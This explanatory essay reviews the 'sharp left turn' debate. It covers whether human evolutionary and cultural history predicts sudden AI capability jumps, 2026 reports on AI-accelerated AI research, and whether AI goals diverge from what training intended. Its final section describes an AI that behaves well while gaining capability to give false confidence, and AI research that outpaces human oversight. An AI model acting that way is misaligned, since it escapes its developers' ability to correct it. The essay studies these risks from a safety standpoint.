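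Pointing to culture does not refute Yudkowsky, because he already allows for that later knowledge. A small change in how well people retained what they learned could have been enough to turn stagnation into growth. But the nuclear plant came at least tens of thousands of years after the change in the brain, and a whole society had to build it. So human history is better evidence that a small improvement can eventually have enormous effects than that one newly trained system will become powerful at once.

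### Learning without outside help

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that sets up a training run, and a lifetime of learning to the run itself. But he thinks the cultural explanation makes human history more worrying. If people have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them better brains or new lessons. Language models, by contrast, had improved only because people kept supplying data, computing power and better methods.

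According to Byrnes, human progress has three ingredients. People generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on the results. He says Pope's argument covers only the first. Language models can take in huge quantities of ideas, but without selection they would fill up with nonsense. The second and third ingredients are close to what distinguishes cumulative culture from an ordinary tradition.

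Byrnes's argument relies on the claim that human brains have not changed. That claim is doubtful over 100,000 years, because skulls were still becoming rounder for much of that time and selection has continued since. It is safer for the last few centuries, when people transformed their abilities without much genetic change.

AI also wastes learning in a way that Pope's third premise overlooks. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 retained nothing of a new idea that someone had explained to it in an earlier conversation. That learning was lost, much as an animal's is when it dies. Byrnes made a similar point about the public models of 2025, which could build on their own ideas within a conversation but could not revise their permanent knowledge as a person does. If AI systems became able to keep and improve what they learn on the job, the change would closely resemble the beginning of cumulative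 culture. Byrnes expects such a transition to be more gradual than a single training run.

### AI research by late 2026

Pope described two feedback loops that might cause very fast AI progress. AI systems could help with AI research, or they could collect and improve the data they learn from. He expected progress from either loop to be less abrupt than the jump in human capability, because neither would suddenly release a process many thousands of times faster than anything before it.

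AI has started helping to build AI. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people.

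A better measure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

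The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

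A doubling is tiny compared with Pope's 100,000, and so far it fits his prediction of a less abrupt rise. But steady automation can produce a late surge. If research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI completes a share x of them in almost no time, then:

speedup = 1 / (1 − x)

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes as the last human tasks are automated. Pope expected a sharp upturn sooner, around when AI contributes more to the research than people do. The formula behind these figures leaves out the time and computing power experiments need, which could hold research back well before it becomes 100 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

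The second loop has also grown. In 2023, Pope cited methods in which models rewrote text and then trained on it. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. The model tries a problem repeatedly, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers, so the model learns from its own successful work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

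Pope thought a model could go only so far this way without new experiments. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own when Byrnes first wrote, but AI systems have since settled several, which counts against the idea that they can only repeat what people already know. Mathematics is an unusually favorable case, though, because software can check a proof perfectly, and nothing similar exists for economics or military strategy.

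Writers disagree about whether either loop resembles human history. Mowshowitz compares AI research by AI to people working out how to teach one another. Byrnes thinks the equivalent would be early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they never did. Pope and Soares note that people have not been able to redesign their own brains. If Byrnes, Pope and Soares are right, the best current reason to expect fast progress does not come from prehistory. It would be just as good if human capability had risen slowly, and Pope's objection to the analogy would not weaken it even if the objection were entirely correct.

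### The separate question of alignment

An explanation of the speed of human progress does not tell us what to expect about an AI's goals. An AI that improves slowly and smoothly could still end up with goals its developers never intended, and one that improves very suddenly could keep the goals it had.

The usual evidence that human goals diverged from genetic fitness is that people use contraception and eat for pleasure instead of trying to spread their genes. Soares expects an AI's alignment to fail at the same time as its abilities jump. Human history fits that timing badly. By Yudkowsky's own account, the divergence had still not happened when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in capability. It came later, during a quick burst of new technology that included contraception. A delay might be worse for developers, since a system could behave well through most of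 its rise and give them false confidence.

Some writers deny that there was much of a failure, since there are about eight billion people and most still want children. Kulveit adds that selection kept brains mostly aligned in every other species. But in most countries women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady.

Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She sensibly gives them a taste for sugar and a love of exploring. She then goes away, and returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control pills. Whether she is pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, but she would certainly be surprised. Developers might be equally surprised by an AI system that had been inventing new options for itself.

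Pope replies that selection never trained anyone's behavior directly. It built a brain with certain appetites, and each person then learned from their own surroundings. A person born today is therefore a new learner with new lessons, rather than an ancient human moved to a city. AI developers, by contrast, can train directly on the behavior they want. This difference is important, but it doesn't reassure Mowshowitz, because if goals depend so heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details can't be sure of getting the same goals.

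Yudkowsky anticipates objections based on how evolution differs from AI training. He answers that humans are the only known case in which an outer process produced general intelligence, and that their goals ended up different from what that process selected for. One case is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a poor basis for estimating how likely the same result is under a very different process.

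Another argument is that goals should generalize further than abilities, because people can usually say what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI system could learn to oppose it too before it has the skill. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that the motive would stay the same while the system repeatedly changed how it understood the world.

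Pope suggested testing some of this directly by checking whether any of eleven recent advances in capability made any of eight alignment techniques work less well. He expected few serious problems among the 88 pairs. Such tests are much better evidence about AI than anything from prehistory. Mowshowitz objects that techniques that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones, and no test on today's systems can fully rule that out.

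Perhaps the biggest difference between Ev and AI developers is that she was absent for so long. Natural selection can take thousands of years to respond to a new habit, as it did with milk drinking, while contraception changed family size within a few generations. Developers can watch a model, retrain it or turn it off. But this advantage shrinks if AI systems do research faster than people can follow it. Kaplan writes that, because alignment is so uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI agents do and how well people oversee the agents' actions.
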